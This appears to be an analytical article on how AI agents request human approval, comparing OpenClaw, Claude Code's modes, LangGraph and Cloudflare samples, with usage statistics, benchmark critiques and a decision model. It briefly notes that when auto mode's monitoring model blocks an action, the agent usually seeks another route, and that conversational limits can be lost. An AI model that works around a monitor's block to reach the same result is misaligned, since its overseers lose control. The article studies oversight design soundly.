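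*Exec approvals* describes how OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, handles commands it wants to run on a computer. If the user has set it to ask about commands outside an approved list, it sends a request to all connected approval screens. If it can't reach any screen, it refuses the command, unless the user has chosen a different fallback. According to an earlier version of the documentation, a request also counts as refused once its time runs out. This timeout rule is e(t)A, except that the final A is always the same decision.

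A sample expense-approval program in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* comes closest to a planned sequence. It schedules a reminder after 4 hours and an escalation to a manager after 24, and a separate time limit ends the wait with an error after seven days. The sample only writes a line to a log at each of these points, so the developer has to add the code that contacts somebody.

In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code, which changed the usual strategy from e to A. In auto mode, a second model checks actions that might be risky, and if it blocks one, Claude usually looks for another route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Another mode, dontAsk, is for unattended runs and refuses every action that would need approval.

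| System | What triggers a request | If nobody answers | Notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual mode | Most edits, commands and network use | The work stays paused | e |
| LangGraph | A stopping point set by the developer | The work stays paused | e |
| OpenClaw, set to ask | A command outside the approved list | The software refuses the command | e(t)A |
| Cloudflare's sample | A step set by the developer | A manager gets the request after a day | e₁(24 h)e₂ |
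| Claude Code, auto mode | Repeated blocks by the second model | The blocked action waits | A, then e |
| Claude Code, dontAsk mode | Nothing | No request is open | A |

Manual mode and LangGraph's basic pause transfer control once and then wait indefinitely, as the first version of Friday did. OpenClaw's time limit resembles the five-minute limit later added to Friday. Whether these systems request approval depends on the action and sometimes on how much damage it could do, but not on whether the user is at a desk or how many people are waiting. They provide most of what a developer would need to write a rule based on both, but the developer would have to work out the time limits and the fallback without their help.

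### When a refusal leaves people waiting

Refusing is a sensible fallback for most commands because it leaves everything as it was, as when a program doesn't delete a folder. But when colleagues are waiting for a meeting, doing nothing can do harm. In the first meeting example, with a 50% chance of a reply, asking and waiting without limit was worth −3.5. Suppose the assistant needs approval to tell the colleagues whether its user is coming, and the software refuses the message at three o'clock if the user hasn't replied. The colleagues still hear nothing, so the plan is still worth −3.5. If the assistant could announce its own guess at three, the plan would be worth 3. With these figures, refusing is better than guessing only if the guess would be right less than about 27% of the time.

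A short message saying that the user hasn't replied would also help, but it may need approval too. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* explains that a team can require its agents to ask before they send an email or add a calendar event. Under such a rule, the assistant can't tell anyone about the delay without permission from the user who is causing it. The user could solve this by approving such messages in advance.

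The timing of the approval request also matters. Suppose an assistant may book rooms freely but has to ask before it emails anyone. It moves a meeting to a larger room, drafts a notice to the attendees and waits for approval. If the user is away, the attendees go to the old room. The assistant followed its permissions, but it should have asked about the room and the notice together, before moving the meeting.

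Scheduled work makes an unanswered request more likely, because the user may not know that the agent is running. In its instructions for an agent that prepares sales meetings, OpenAI says that workspace agents ask by default before making changes. It recommends a test run before relying on scheduled delivery, to see what happens when the agent tries to create its file and send its email.

Other agents may also need to know the result. Both Claude Code and OpenClaw can use subagents, which are agents that a main agent starts to do part of a task. Anthropic's subagents can't ask the user clarifying questions. When a person refuses a command, OpenClaw notifies the main agent so that it can stop waiting, but doesn't notify subagents. STEAM's rules would have required agents to tell each other when part of a joint plan could not go ahead. With current products, the developer has to make sure this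 happens.

### How users respond to requests

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts and reject 3%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These figures presumably exclude prompts that nobody answered. Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands that users are right to approve. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which suggests that they look more closely when asked about the whole task. Some of these rejections may be requests for changes, since users can send a plan back with comments.

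Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. A research firm hired 1,053 testers, told them they were in a coding study, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode's second model blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

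The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so owners of real files might be more careful. Anthropic was also using the results to support a change to its product. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% compares people under the same conditions, and it matters for any planner that decides when to ask. Each unnecessary question interrupts the user and may also make their later answers worse. The strategy model leaves out this second effect, because it lets the quality of a user's decision change with time but not with the number of earlier questions.

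Suppose this reduces the value of the user's decision from 10 to 4 in the earlier example, where Friday's decision is worth 2 and the user replies in 5 minutes on average. The rule for taking back control would then give a limit of about 5 minutes instead of 9.6.

Many users avoid approval requests. In June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. These users had in effect chosen A in advance, often for a very broad range of commands.

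Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Some of the difference in approvals may also arise because people who stay for 750 sessions were more willing to trust the agent from the start.

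Watching an agent only works if the user is there. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so the user was probably still at the screen when it ended, as LookOut's user was. By January 2026, however, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. A customer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* let an agent work from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. In Manual mode, a request at 10:30 p.m. might have stopped the work until the next morning. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* gives as a reason for the change that users who had to approve every step couldn't start a large task and walk away.

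None of these figures measures how long requests stay open or how many go unanswered. They also come from programming, where someone who answers late usually delays their own work.

### Tests that involve other people

Tests of office assistants often leave out the approval step. In *EmailBench* (2026), which tests agents on email and calendar tasks, all eight configurations receive the same short prompt, which tells the agent to use the tools for creating, changing, deleting and sending directly. The agent therefore has control of every decision (A).

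A meeting agent in *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) also acts alone. It checks the participants' calendars, then creates the meeting or, if there is a conflict, stops and writes a note describing it. It never asks anyone which appointment could move. The calendar tool reads a fixed set of data and the scheduling tool only returns a confirmation or an error, so no participant can be late, change plans or fail to answer.

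The phone tasks in *AOHP* (2026) come closer to coordination. In one, the agent texts Carl to ask which room a board review is in, changes the meeting's start time while it waits, and adds the room when Carl replies. The task tests whether an agent can keep working while a question is open, but it assumes that Carl will answer.

In another task, a colleague proposes a meeting time by text. If the user is busy, the agent must decline and also tell the organiser of the existing meeting that the user can't attend it. An agent that follows these instructions leaves its user with neither meeting. Task completion is therefore not a good measure of whether the people involved end up coordinated.

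Neither these tests nor Anthropic's usage data provide evidence of a team breaking down because a language-model assistant was waiting for approval. None of them was designed to detect such failures, so little can be inferred from them about how often the failures happen. The evidence for expecting them comes from the Electric Elves and the documented behaviour of the software.

An experiment could measure this by giving each member of several small groups an assistant and calling some members away at random. The groups would use different fallbacks, such as waiting, refusing, or deciding after a few minutes. The researchers would record both the time colleagues lost and the number of wrong cancellations, since a fallback that reduces one may increase the other.

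### What to take from the older work

Mirsky and colleagues recommend transfer-of-control strategies for deciding when an assistant should act, ask for information, seek authorisation or return control. For language-model assistants, the strategies would also have to account for uncertainty about what a tool call will do, whether anyone can undo it, and what the assistant is allowed to do. Mirsky and colleagues also want users to be able to limit an agent's choices, as Friday's users did with their rules, without listing every action.

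Mirsky and colleagues' most useful suggestion for teams is that the software running an agent should record responsibilities and outstanding commitments as well as the step the agent has reached. Suppose an assistant asks for approval at 2:55 to tell four colleagues that its user will be late. LangGraph's saved state would show that the program is waiting for an answer about a message. A record of commitments would also show that four people expect the user at three. If the user has not replied by then, that record gives the software a reason to send a holding message or postpone the meeting. Mirsky and colleagues propose this as a direction for research and have not tested it.

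Language models could also make the older methods easier to apply. Friday's designers had to choose its states, probabilities and rewards by hand. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that language models can generate this kind of structured knowledge, although somebody still has to check it.

### What is harder now

Friday chose among a few actions for each meeting, so its designers could estimate how good each choice was likely to be. A language-model assistant can write any message to anyone, and most of its decisions have no close match in its records. It can report its confidence, as the meeting agent in *Simplicity is Enough* must do with every result. But a score of 0.7 is useful to a planner only if the agent is right about 70% of the time when it gives that score. In the first meeting example, acting alone was worth 1 when the assistant's guess was right 70% of the time. If the true figure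 is 60%, it is worth −2.

Reply times should be easier to estimate because the software handles every request, but a developer has to save the right data. Cloudflare's sample approval record stores the time of the decision but not the time of the request. The developer would have to add the request time and keep unanswered requests, since leaving them out would make users look quicker to reply than they are.

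Some tool calls also cannot be undone. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About half of the calls were for software engineering, where a programmer can often restore an earlier version. An office assistant that mostly writes to people would probably make a much higher share of irreversible calls, so it could less often act first and let the user correct the result.

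Finally, some decisions need a person's authorisation however good the agent's judgement is. Cloudflare lists regulatory requirements among the reasons to ask for approval, and Anthropic lets an organisation require a person's approval for particular tools even in auto mode. Mirsky and colleagues add that an agent should still respect the limits its user has chosen as its autonomy grows. In these cases, a strategy can't end with A if A means carrying out the action, because the agent lacks the authority to do so.

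The agent can still look for someone else with the authority to decide. Scerri and colleagues left out strategies that ask several people at once, but current software makes this easy to do. Suppose two managers' reply times are independent and memoryless, with an average of five minutes each. If either can approve, the average wait falls to 2.5 minutes. If both must approve, as in another of Cloudflare's samples, the average wait rises to 7.5 minutes, though the second approval may prevent some mistakes.

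A user can also authorise a fallback in advance, for example by allowing the assistant to postpone any internal meeting once, by 15 minutes, if there is no reply. The agent can then act without a reply and stay within its authority. The software should store such permissions and limits as fixed rules. In Claude Code's auto mode, the second model also respects limits that the user states in conversation, such as an instruction to wait for a review. But these limits can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to set a rule that blocks the action.
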